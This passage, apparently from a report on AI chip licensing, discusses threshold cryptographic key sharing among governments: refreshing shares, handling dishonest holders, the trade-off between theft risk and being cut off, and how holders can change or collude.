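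If enough holders still have valid shares, they can restore a lost one. Herzberg and colleagues' scheme can also detect damaged shares and secretly recover the correct ones. But refreshing the shares could destroy the key if holders erased their old shares too early, for example if all five did so when only two had received valid new ones. Holders should therefore keep their old shares until enough of them have confirmed that the new ones work, even though this gives a thief slightly longer to steal the old ones.

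A dishonest holder might also sabotage signing by sending wrong values. Brandão and Peralta accept designs in which this can stop a signature if availability isn't critical. Availability is critical for licensing, which is why an authority should choose a design that identifies the dishonest holder so the others can sign without it.

### Governments as key holders

If several governments share control of a licensing system, they may worry more about being cut off than about theft. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip could run on a license signed by any one of a group of major states. No state could then disable another's chips unless all the others in the group also refused to sign. But a thief would need only one state's key, which is the 1-of-5 case in the table. If each state's key had a 5% chance of being stolen each year, someone would steal a usable key about once every four years.

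Requiring signatures from three of five states would make theft much less likely, but three states could then agree to stop licensing a fourth state's chips. Smaller states may object to having no say. Aarne and Petrie propose that a bloc of them act as one key holder. The bloc could split its own key among its members, and chips would receive only one ordinary signature from the bloc.

The holders will also change over time, as agencies close and governments fall out. With separate signatures, the authority can remove a holder by updating the list of verification keys on each chip, but chips that miss the update will still accept the former holder's signature. With a joint signature, the remaining holders can create new shares for a new group without updating the chips. However, any three former holders who secretly kept shares from the same period could still assemble the key.

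The same flexibility could help one side win a dispute over who the rightful holders are. Any three of the five holders could divide the key among a new group and leave the other two out. The chips would accept the new group's signatures, and the chips' owners could not tell from a license that a different group now controlled the key.
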